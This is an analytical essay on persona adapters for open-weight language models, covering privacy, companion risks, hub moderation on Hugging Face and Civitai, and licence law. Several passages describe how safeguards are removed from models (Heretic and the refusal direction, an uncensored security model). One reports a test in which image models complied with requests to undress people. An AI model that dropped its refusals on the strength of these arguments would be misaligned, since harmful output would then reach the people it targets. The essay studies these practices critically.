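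The packages are meant to represent people who are "real or fictional, personal or public, living or historical", and the technique does not require anyone's consent. Anyone who has the chat logs can train the adapter, including a former partner after a breakup. The logs also contain messages from everyone else in the conversation, who may not know about the project.

Sharing the adapter makes this worse, because language models sometimes repeat training text word for word. A person can read a character card before publishing it and delete an address or a medical detail, but nobody can check an adapter's weights this way, so its maker could publish private messages without realising it.

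Adapters probably add little to fraud at present. A scammer who wants to pose as someone's daughter needs a few convincing messages, and an ordinary model can write those from a handful of examples in the prompt. Training an adapter takes far more of the daughter's writing. A thief who had broken into her account would have enough, and might use an adapter to impersonate her for weeks, but this is conjecture.

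At least one well-known case involves grief. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian man, used a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He gave the site's language model some of her old messages and a short description, and he found the conversations comforting, the San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2021. The site didn't use an adapter on a home computer, and it ended each simulation after a set amount of use. Such an adapter would have no such limit, which might help one mourner and keep another from ever accepting the death. One case isn't enough to tell which outcome is more common.

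### Companions

Most of what the public knows about harm from AI companions comes from commercial services. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to the lawsuit, he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Users make most of the characters on that service, so the case concerns a community-made persona, but the company ran the model and could have changed it.

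Some of the danger should also apply to characters that people run themselves, because a lonely teenager reads the same kind of affectionate text whether it comes from a server or a home computer. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, mostly with LoRA adapters, became less accurate, especially when users were sad. That study is more relevant to home use than any lawsuit, though it measured wrong answers rather than dependence or self-harm.

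Other findings apply less well to models run at home. Companion companies can profit when people talk for longer, and some of their apps send messages to draw users back, whereas a model on a home computer usually runs only when its owner opens it. But a company can also check users' ages, detect talk of suicide and show a crisis line. The only safeguard on a home model is its safety training, which role-play training often weakens.

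Users also differ, because running a model at home takes some technical skill and usually a decent graphics card, which rules out most small children but not teenagers who play video games. Many people also use modified models without installing anything, through role-play websites like those Lin and colleagues found. These sites deserve particular attention from researchers because their models' refusals are weak, they charge for conversation, and they may have far fewer safety staff than Character.AI.

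A companion adapter adds less risk than companions pose in general, since a text card can already make an ordinary model affectionate. The adapter mainly adds persistence. Maiya and colleagues showed that trained personas were, on average, the hardest to dislodge with instructions. Persistence is pleasant in a story, but a companion should be able to drop its character when a user talks about suicide. A persistent persona might be worse at this, and makers could test for the problem fairly easily.

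### What people gain from modifying models

The marginal test applies equally to benefits. Many of them come from the ability to adapt an open-weight model and do not require removing its refusals. NTIA mentions that users can train a model on a language or culture missing from its original data. A small community can do this without waiting for a large company to invest in its language. People can also run the adapted model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to a developer. Researchers with little money can study how a model works by changing it, as in many of the experiments on persona training.

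Accessibility may be another benefit, though there is little evidence for it. Someone who is losing the ability to speak could train an adapter on their own messages, so that a typing aid suggests sentences in their style rather than a generic assistant's. This is the same technique that acnlabs offers for imitating other people, except that here the person being imitated has agreed to it.

Refusals can hinder fiction writing, such as when a novelist needs a convincing abuser. But refusing might be right if a user were describing their own life, and a model can't always distinguish the two cases. A novelist using a closed model has to accept the developer's compromise between them.

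Some people object to that compromise on principle, because a developer's decisions about what a model will discuss are editorial and can be political. In 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a whole modified model based on China's DeepSeek-R1 and retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity had deliberately removed trained refusals, but few people outside China would call the model harmful.

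Security testing is the strongest practical argument for models that don't refuse, because defenders often have to build an attack to check whether a flaw is serious. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with an early version of Mythos. Baptista and Chen explain that Mythos is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. So Anthropic, which criticises Z.ai's lax safeguards, agrees that some defenders need a model without cybersecurity safeguards, and the dispute is over who should have one.

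Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide access to models because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI. This argument is persuasive for large software companies but less so for a school or a small clinic that takes months to install an update, because an attacker can use the flaw as soon as the model finds it. A small organisation also benefits only if someone there, or at its software supplier, has time to use the model.

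### Weidmann, Woodward and Arditi

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that removes what he calls "censorship" from models. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article, reports that Weidmann also says most demand comes from legitimate research. A model without refusals is not a weapon in itself. The claim about research is harder to accept, because the applications people build with these models are more often chatbots and role-play services, and nobody has surveyed the people who download them.

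Woodward calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks Hugging Face needs to discuss making them available to everyone, but accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate flaws. According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

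Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made the technique possible, feels "a bit torn". Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model without losing all its safeguards.

Most people who want a pirate or a sarcastic assistant don't need help with ransomware, so persona adapters are a natural place to try preserving a model's refusals. For example, Zhao and colleagues developed a training penalty that let models play villains while keeping most of their refusals. This would be less useful to security testers and novelists, who may need the answers that the safeguards block. For security testers, Anthropic vets organisations before giving them access to Mythos, but nobody can vet the users of a file that anyone can copy.

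## How do model hubs moderate what users upload?

Model hubs have rules much like a social network's, but enforce them unevenly and seem to rely mostly on uploaders' descriptions of their own files. Removing a file is only partly effective, because anyone who saved it can upload it again under another name. The best-documented cases involve whole language models, voice models and image adapters, not text persona adapters, so some of what follows about personas is inference.

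### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

An adapter is harder to moderate than a picture because a moderator can't tell how it behaves by looking at its files. Someone has to attach it to the right base model and talk to it, and a bad trait may appear only in some conversations. In practice, a moderator often has little to go on except the file name and model card, both written by the uploader.

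Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a model is both a container and a tool. It contains content because it memorises some of its training text. The open-weight model GPT-J, for instance, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine facts from different places, such as a person's work biography and old social media posts, into a profile that nobody published. A hub can't easily check for this in advance, especially if it has never seen the training data.

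A model can be harmful by design, by capability or by use. Gorwa and Veale compare these to the legal standards of intent, strict liability and knowledge, respectively. Suppose someone trains an adapter on a former partner's messages and uploads it as "Anna". A moderator looking for harmful intent would find only a woman's name and perhaps an empty model card. A moderator who waited for evidence of harm would act only after the real Anna, or someone who knew her, found the file and complained. A moderator who judged the adapter by what it could do would see the danger, but only if they tested it and knew that Anna was a real person. That standard would also cover many harmless files, since almost any language model can write a scam email.

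Intended use is the easiest of these for a hub to check, but this gives uploaders with bad intentions a reason to write as little as possible on the model card.

### What hubs were doing in 2023

Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub (a site for sharing software) and Civitai (a hub for image models), and identified four main practices.

One way hubs moderate uploads is to make a model harder to reach without removing it. A hub can stop visitors from trying the model in a browser, require an account, keep the model off the front page, or make users accept terms and hand over contact details. These obstacles deter casual misuse but do little to stop someone willing to download the files and run them elsewhere. The hubs also didn't verify the contact details.

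Hubs also use licences as rules. Hugging Face may remove a model that violates its licence. Developers put many kinds of conditions in these licences, so Hugging Face staff can end up interpreting terms they did not write. Gorwa and Veale regard this as a more expensive and less consistent form of ordinary moderation.

Some developers and hubs add safety features, such as a filter that checks each image before the user sees it. The filter is usually separate code that anyone with the files can delete.

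Finally, hubs make some of their policy in public. In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers protested, because they normally publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub consulted its users on a new rule and narrowed its draft to target cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Hugging Face's staff have debated individual models on those models' discussion pages. Gorwa and Veale doubted that a large site could hold such debates for every disputed model.

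Growth has made reviewing uploads even harder. Hugging Face had about 300,000 models in August 2023. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

Automated checks can help with malware. Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. But the checks can miss malicious uploads. ThreatRoundup reports that the account that uploaded a fake Llama model in November 2026 returned five hours later with another malicious upload, which had no weights and drew no warning. Scanning for malicious code also can't show how a persona will treat a lonely user.

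### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, contained little about moderation except that the company could remove anything at its sole discretion. A policy from August 2022 set rules for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of restrictions for everything on the site. Under the new policy, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

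Hugging Face's current policy bans sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, publishing other people's private information and infringing intellectual property, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face may act immediately on clear violations. Users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders who disagree can complain by email.

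The company may also moderate content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, which it does not specify (as ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes). This discretion is useful when new kinds of file appear faster than anyone can write rules for them, but it also means the company can remove a model even if the uploader followed every published rule.

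An adapter trained on a former partner's messages would probably break the privacy rule. The warm companion that agrees with a sad user's false beliefs would break none of these rules. Uncensored models are harder to classify because the rule on hacking depends on what the maker designed a model to do. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards isn't necessarily designing it for attacks.

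Hugging Face also has milder measures, but they depend heavily on the uploader. An uploader can gate a model so that people must accept conditions before downloading it. Kliukovkin's census showed that few makers of adapters do this.

An uploader can also add a "not-for-all-audiences" label, which shows a warning to anyone who visits the page. Visitors can click through the warning, and Hugging Face lets users turn these warnings off in their settings. Staff sometimes ask for the label publicly, as no-mad did for one repository in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. The label doesn't distinguish a model for explicit romance from one that helps with fraud. It also appears only on the hub's own page, so someone who installs a copy from another service, such as Ollama, wouldn't see it.

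Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as central to the company's rules, both for what users see and for how people's identities appear. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing competing considerations in each context, with discussion open to the company and its community. This approach could treat a satirist differently from a stalker who uploads a similar file. But it works only for files that someone has noticed, and it makes decisions hard to predict.

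### How Hugging Face has applied its rules

The closest case to a persona adapter is GPT-4chan. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, announced that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum, which is notorious for far-right hate. He had let a bot running the model post more than 30,000 messages on the forum. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in their browsers. A graduate student prompted it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another was a conspiracy theory about Jews.

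Hugging Face did not yet have a content policy that covered Kilcher's model. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff looked for a licence or form of gating that would limit the model to research, found none, and eventually blocked access completely. Some users objected to the block, one on the grounds that "a model is a tool". Researchers who build hate speech detectors, for example, might have had a good use for it.

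GPT-4chan was an easy case in one respect, because Kilcher had published a video showing what he had done with the model. Few uploads come with such clear evidence of misuse.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that could generate audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder said one was removed because the licence of its underlying software prohibited political uses and Hugging Face's terms prohibited impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found that the hub still hosted essentially the same kind of model for Joe Biden, then the US president. The licence might not have applied to the Biden models if their makers had used other software, but the impersonation rule should have.

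One possible innocent explanation is that Hugging Face acted on a complaint about Xi and received none about Biden. It published one takedown request with parts blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the Chinese government, the software's developers or somebody else. It published no request for another of the models, named after Winnie the Pooh. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which made the removals look worse.

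Hugging Face relied on an incidental clause in a software licence to decide a question about political satire. In 2021, GitHub received a request to remove similar Xi models on the grounds that they broke Chinese law. It apparently did not remove them worldwide, since Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from Europe. Gorwa and Veale also point out that mocking a head of state is legitimate speech under international human rights norms.

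In the most recent case, in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards stayed up on the same account. Its name did not mention attacks, and users could get its files by accepting conditions. If the name was the problem, an uploader could get around the rule by choosing a different one. But the name doesn't explain the outcome, because in November Stokel-Walker found models from other accounts that were openly advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. It seems to respond to individual complaints rather than search systematically, though this is a guess.

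### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai, a site for sharing fine-tuned versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Much of its traffic came from people making pornography. Staff admitted early on that they had copied standard terms of service and that none of them were lawyers. When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitations.

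In mid-2023 Civitai introduced stricter rules that still let users share models of real people but banned suggestive depictions of them. A human moderator reviewed new images from such a model only if the uploader had marked it as representing a real person, which gave anyone planning to make abusive images a reason to leave it unmarked. Civitai also ran a bounty system that let users offer rewards for models of particular people. Some users had begun to prepare for removals, and one described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model among their favourites in case the site took them down.

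Civitai made a much larger change in May 2025, when it announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban all models of real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that it deleted at least 50,000. Users had already organised to save copies, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Most depicted female celebrities, but the copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a moderator reading their pages would not know that they depicted anyone. Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions.

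About a tenth of the models deleted from Civitai had turned up on Hugging Face. The share that survived may be higher, since people could have saved copies on their own computers or on other sites. Still, the ban probably reduced access, because someone who had casually searched Civitai for a celebrity's name would find nothing by doing the same on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies fairly easily. The researchers' list included a digital fingerprint for each deleted file, and a hub can compare fingerprints automatically. The comparison finds only exact copies, because changing a single number in an adapter gives it a new fingerprint. But people who upload thousands of files may not bother to alter them.

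It is less clear whether Hugging Face's rules required it to remove the celebrity models. 404 Media found that the content policy explicitly prohibited sexual content made without consent, but not models of real people. Yet the list of restrictions from August 2023 had included "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and Hugging Face had cited impersonation when it removed the Xi model. If it had applied that reasoning generally, it would have had to remove the celebrity models too.

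The payment companies succeeded where user complaints and critical press coverage had not, presumably because Civitai needed them to collect money. But the companies were protecting their own reputations and had little reason to consider what else a ban would remove. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for satire.

### Demos that run on the hub's own servers

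Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small applications that let visitors use a model in a browser. The model runs on servers that Hugging Face provides, so the company could filter requests and answers, as Character.AI can.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report by the non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces that generate or edit images. On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. It then used the language model GLM-5.2 to analyze the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these contained a check on the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

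AI Forensics also tested nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. To avoid harming anyone, a researcher used a picture of an AI-generated person and asked each model to undress them. Seven complied with a single plain request.

In the last part of the study, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what people asked for but always returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The AI model Gemma 4 classified 73% of these as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so most apparent victims were not celebrities.

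The study's code review covered only what each Space's author had written, so it could have missed a filter built into the model or an outside service. The study also left out private and gated Spaces. The researchers checked some of Gemma's classifications by hand but did not publish an error rate, and they could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. I don't think that follows. They recorded no information about users, so they can't say how many people made the requests. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. People turned away by other services may also have been more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. The figure shows that many people try to use such tools for abuse, but it's a poor estimate of how common this is across the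 hub.

AI Forensics notified Hugging Face before publication and says it included some of the company's feedback. The researchers also found posts on the hub that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. A moderator can recognise the purpose of such posts without testing a model, which suggests that technical difficulty is only part of the problem and that Hugging Face could have put more effort into finding openly posted material.

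Nobody seems to have done a similar audit of Spaces that host text personas. Filtering these personas would be harder, because a nude image is easier to detect than a companion that slowly encourages someone to cut off their friends.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December, the deal still needed clearance from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important channel for distributing AI models, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals.

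The agreement has shown no sign so far of changing moderation. Hugging Face removed the hacking model a month after the announcement, but nothing connects the two events. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but did not mention rules about what users may upload.

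The purchase could make moderation stricter or looser. Nvidia could afford many more moderators, and it may worry more than a smaller company about headlines that connect it to sexual deepfakes. But it also has reasons to keep uploading easy, because it sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models and is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. It will be hard to tell whether a new owner has changed anything without knowing how many moderators Hugging Face has now and how many files they remove.

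### Does removal work?

Removing a popular file seldom makes it disappear. In 2019 GitHub quickly took down copies of DeepNude, a program that generated naked pictures of women from ordinary photos, yet several imitations were available on the site in autumn 2023. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers, but people soon shared it through BitTorrent, a network with no central host. Redistributed copies of uncensored language models often outlast the originals.

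Even so, making a harmful tool less convenient can prevent some harm. Much of the demand that AI Forensics recorded probably came from people who wanted a free tool in their browser. Some of them would follow a removed model to another site or learn to run it at home, but others would give up. Removing an adapter from a hub can also keep it out of searches for the victim's name, even if a few strangers still have copies.

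Moderation that pushes users to other sites has drawbacks too. By late 2023 there was already a peer-to-peer hub, Shoggoth, that its designers intended to be impossible to moderate. Someone who moves to a hub like that for a harmless villain persona may lose the malware scans and warning labels that Hugging Face provides. But such a hub would be less convenient and would probably attract far fewer people.

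Hubs also remove material they should have kept. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice that the complaint was mistaken, then set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such demands. The maker of a small persona adapter is unlikely to get similar public or legal support. On Civitai, users complained that automated filters removed legitimate models while leaving up seriously harmful ones, including models that depicted children.

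Keyword filters could easily misjudge personas. A filter that searched for the word "evil" would flag research adapters such as hasiburrahman's and many fantasy villains, but it would miss a persona named "Test model" that imitates a real woman. Gorwa and Veale suggest searching model cards for suspicious words, training classifiers to flag files for review and hiring staff to look for harmful models. If people make the final decisions, this could catch models openly advertised for hacking without automatically deleting the fantasy villains. It would also be much cheaper than testing every upload.

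The case for removing a file is strongest when it targets an identifiable person who hasn't consented. An adapter built to depict a particular woman naked or to imitate her private messages has few legitimate uses, and she can't protect herself by being careful about what she downloads. A hub should act quickly on her complaint and look for exact copies of the file. Satire of politicians needs an exception, which moderators will sometimes misapply.

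Uncensored models are a harder case, because security testers and novelists also use them and determined attackers can make their own. 何 describes the dispute as one about whether open hubs should copy the restrictions of closed models. A hub could choose something in between, such as hosting these models but not recommending them or running them as free demos. Hugging Face already has the means to do this, but it would still have to decide which models count as uncensored. Uploaders would have less reason to hide what a model does if an honest description led to a warning instead of deletion.

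## What do licences require of adapter makers, and can anyone enforce them?

Depending on the base model, someone who shares a persona adapter may have to include a copy of a licence, put "Llama" at the start of the adapter's name, or forbid people from using it as a sexual chatbot. Many people ignore terms like these, and model developers have rarely tried to enforce them. A developer who sued might well lose, because copyright may not cover model weights and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

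### Four kinds of licence

A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with a model. According to Laufer and colleagues, at least 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face are permissive, and most of these are Apache 2.0 or MIT, the two best known. Other licences restrict what people may do with a model, and Longpre and colleagues found that models under these licences make up a growing share of downloads.

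The table compares Apache 2.0 with three restrictive licences: Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* as modified in April 2026, and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is a "responsible AI" licence written for the image model Stable Diffusion, and similar licences cover some language models.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma | OpenRAIL-M |
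|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an adapter a derivative? | Arguably not | Probably, but the term is undefined | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| What must its maker pass on? | Licence text, existing notices | Licence text, notice file, "Built with Llama" label | Terms, notice file, binding use restrictions | Licence text, existing notices, binding use restrictions |
| Which uses are barred? | None | Those in Meta's policy | Those in Google's policy | Those listed in the licence |
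| What ends the permission? | A patent lawsuit ends the patent rights | Breach, if Meta chooses; some lawsuits | Breach, if Google chooses | A patent lawsuit ends the patent rights |

MIT is simpler than Apache 2.0. It requires only that copies keep the copyright and permission notice, and it has no termination clause.

Apache 2.0's definition of a derivative work excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. An adapter that loads alongside its base model seems to fit this exclusion, whereas a merged model does not. Whether an adapter counts as a derivative makes little difference, because the licence's duties are so light.

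Llama's naming rule can apply even if an adapter is not a derivative. It covers any AI model that someone trains using Llama or its outputs and then distributes, so a Llama version of the Megumin adapter would need a name that starts with "Llama", such as "Llama-Megumin". Even careful makers can miss this. In *TwinLlama 3.1 8B Clean*, kwisschen describes a writing-style adapter as a Llama 3.1 derivative, displays "Built with Llama" and discloses that the training data have a non-commercial licence, but the adapter's name starts with "Twin" instead of "Llama".

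Google's definition of a derivative includes modifications of Gemma, "works based on Gemma" and other models trained to imitate it. If Google terminates the agreement over a breach, the maker must delete both Gemma and the adapter. These terms do not cover Gemma 4, which has a separate licence and is the base of the Sherlock Holmes adapter. Meta recognises the maker as the owner of any derivative and, after termination, requires the maker to delete only Meta's materials, though a Llama adapter is useless without Llama.

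Some licence terms prohibit uses that particular personas are built for. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited impersonating someone without consent, which would rule out an adapter trained to pose as a former partner. The Gemma terms prohibit sexually explicit content made for gratification, and give sexual chatbots as an example. OpenRAIL-M prohibits medical advice, so a doctor persona could breach it. Meta's later policies and Google's prohibit circumventing safety measures, which should cover most deliberately uncensored models. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such rule.

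Licence terms can differ within one family of models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but the 3-billion-parameter version under a non-commercial research licence. The AdelieAI adapter was made for the 7-billion-parameter model, but southglory describes it as inheriting the "Tongyi Qianwen License", a name Alibaba used for the licence of some other Qwen models. If that is a mistake, the adapter looks more restricted than it is.

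### Does copyright cover the weights?

These licences assume that the developer owns something it can license, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that under US law it probably doesn't. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. The developer does choose the data and the training method, but this is much like choosing a prompt for an image generator. The US Copyright Office has generally found that a prompt gives the user too little control over the result to count as its author.

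Copyright also doesn't protect a process or method of operation, however original, and weights are essentially instructions for turning an input into an output. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because compiled software is a translation of code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

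I find this argument fairly convincing, but no court has settled the matter, and The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* calls it an open question. The same doubt applies to any licence a hobbyist puts on an adapter. A person who writes a hundred lines of dialogue for a noir detective probably owns the copyright in the dialogue, but may not own copyright in the weights that training produces from it.

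*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) instead treats training as data compression, which would make the weights a copy or derivative of the works in the training set. A fine-tuned model would then be a derivative of both the base model and the fine-tuning data. Developers could use this theory against adapter makers, but only by accepting that their own models are derivatives of other people's books and articles, which they deny when authors sue them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a model could be a derivative of books it has memorised, but notes that courts had so far been unreceptive to the idea.

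### Does an adapter copy its base model?

If a court did decide that copyright covers the weights, a merged or quantised model would be easy to classify as a copy, because it contains the whole base model in slightly altered form. An adapter would be harder to classify, because its file contains none of the base model's weights. A derivative work normally has to be substantially similar to the original, and an adapter on its own does not resemble its base model.

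The maker still had to copy the base model onto a computer to train the adapter. If copyright covers the weights, the maker needed the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer could attach conditions to that permission. So distributing the adapter might break those conditions, even if the adapter itself copies nothing.

In 1992 an American appeals court allowed the Game Genie, a device that changed how Nintendo games behaved during play. But in 1998 the same court ruled against Micro Star, a company that sold player-made levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained only instructions for arranging the game's artwork, not the artwork itself, but the court held that they produced unauthorised sequels to the game's story. An adapter similarly consists of instructions that have no effect without another work. However, *Duke Nukem 3D* had a hero and a setting that copyright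 could protect, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a table of weights.

### Do the terms bind someone who never agreed?

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract. Users have to accept Meta's terms to download Llama from its official pages, and American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Meta's terms also purport to bind anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model.

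Notice is harder to prove when the file comes from someone other than the original developer. According to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Suppose a hobbyist merges an adapter into Gemma and uploads the result without mentioning Google's terms. A stranger who downloads it has a good argument that they never agreed to those terms. Google tries to prevent this by requiring each distributor to put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next person. If the hobbyist doesn't, Google may have a claim against the hobbyist but will struggle to enforce the restrictions against the stranger.

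Copyright would solve this problem for Google because it applies to everyone, so a stranger who never accepted the licence would still have no permission to copy the model. Who owns the weights is therefore especially important for files that are repeatedly shared.

Even if a contract is valid, federal copyright law can override a state-law claim to enforce it if the claim would create the equivalent of copyright where none exists. After an influential 1996 ruling, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, many American courts upheld such contracts, but Henderson and Lemley report that some have recently moved the other way. The same Llama term could therefore be enforceable in one part of the country but not in another.

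### How often do licence terms get lost?

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, each a parent and a model derived from it. The licences differed in 15% of the pairs, and most changes were from restrictive to permissive. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which passes on Google's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

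The 15% is not a rate of violations, since a maker may put a stricter licence on a derivative of an Apache model, and a pair with matching labels can still break other terms. Laufer and colleagues left adapters out of a related analysis, so this figure may not cover them either. That would be a large gap, because adapters account for about a third of the links between models that Duan (2025) mapped.

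Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the declared licences of 1.6 million models and traced the more popular ones into about 136,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Projects retained licences written specifically for machine learning, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL, in only 0.4% of cases.

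*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, and declared a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's machine-learning licence. The 4.2% survival rate and the first study's rate come from different samples, so they don't show an improvement.

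These rates probably overstate how often people break the rules. A programmer can reasonably release their own code under MIT even if it downloads a Llama model when it runs, because the MIT licence covers only the code and the model remains under Meta's terms. Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels, which they acknowledge may not match the legal position. Still, someone who reads only the project's licence would not learn that the model it uses has restrictions.

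Uploaders often neglect permissive terms too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file in 93.4% of 6,664 models, although Apache 2.0 requires distributors to include a copy. The missing files probably do little harm, because most people can learn what they need from the label on the model card. Missing information about a model's origins is more serious, because without it a user can't work out which other terms might apply. Of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, only 29.6% listed a base model and only 7.1% listed their training data.

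### A Gemma adapter with a Llama licence

The adapters from *Open Character Training* show how hard it can be to tell which licence applies, even when the makers have documented their work well. A mirrored copy of the model card for the Gemma 3 versions, *Personas*, names google/gemma-3-4b-it as the initial model but lists the Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement as the licence. The original card may differ, since a mirror can be out of date.

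The adapters modify Gemma 3, so Google's terms almost certainly treat them as derivatives. Maiya and colleagues would then have to include those terms and a notice file, and pass on the use restrictions. The mirrored card doesn't mention any of this, but the notices could be in other files in the repository. Google lets makers add their own terms if these don't conflict with its own, so a Llama licence could apply alongside the Gemma terms but could not replace them.

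Maiya and colleagues used another Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write some of the training prompts. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* requires a distributed model trained on Llama outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama". Read literally, this could apply to the Gemma adapters, whose repository is called "gemma-3-4b-it-personas". But the duty would come from the Llama 3.3 licence, not 3.1, and it concerns the adapters' name, not their licence. It may also be unenforceable. A post in the forum thread *Distillation and OSS Licensing* argues that such a clause could work as a contractual promise, but that copyright law doesn't clearly treat a model trained on another model's outputs as a derivative.

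Other prompts came from LIMA, a public dataset. According to the card for the misaligned persona's training data, also mirrored, the data follow LIMA's licence, which is CC BY-NC-SA or something stricter. CC BY-NC-SA allows only non-commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same licence. If an adapter counts as an adaptation of its training data, a company could not build the loving persona into a paid app. Otherwise, the restriction applies only to the dataset. The compression theory supports counting the adapter as an adaptation, while the courts' reluctance to treat models as derivatives of their training data supports the opposite view.

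Maiya and colleagues can also choose terms for whatever they own in the adapters, and may have picked the Llama licence deliberately. The simplest explanation, though, is that someone copied the card for their Llama 3.1 misaligned persona and changed the name of the model but not the licence. The mirrored version of that card has the same layout and licence line, and the licence makes sense there because the base model is Llama 3.1. This is only a guess, and the Llama-written prompts are another possible reason for the licence.

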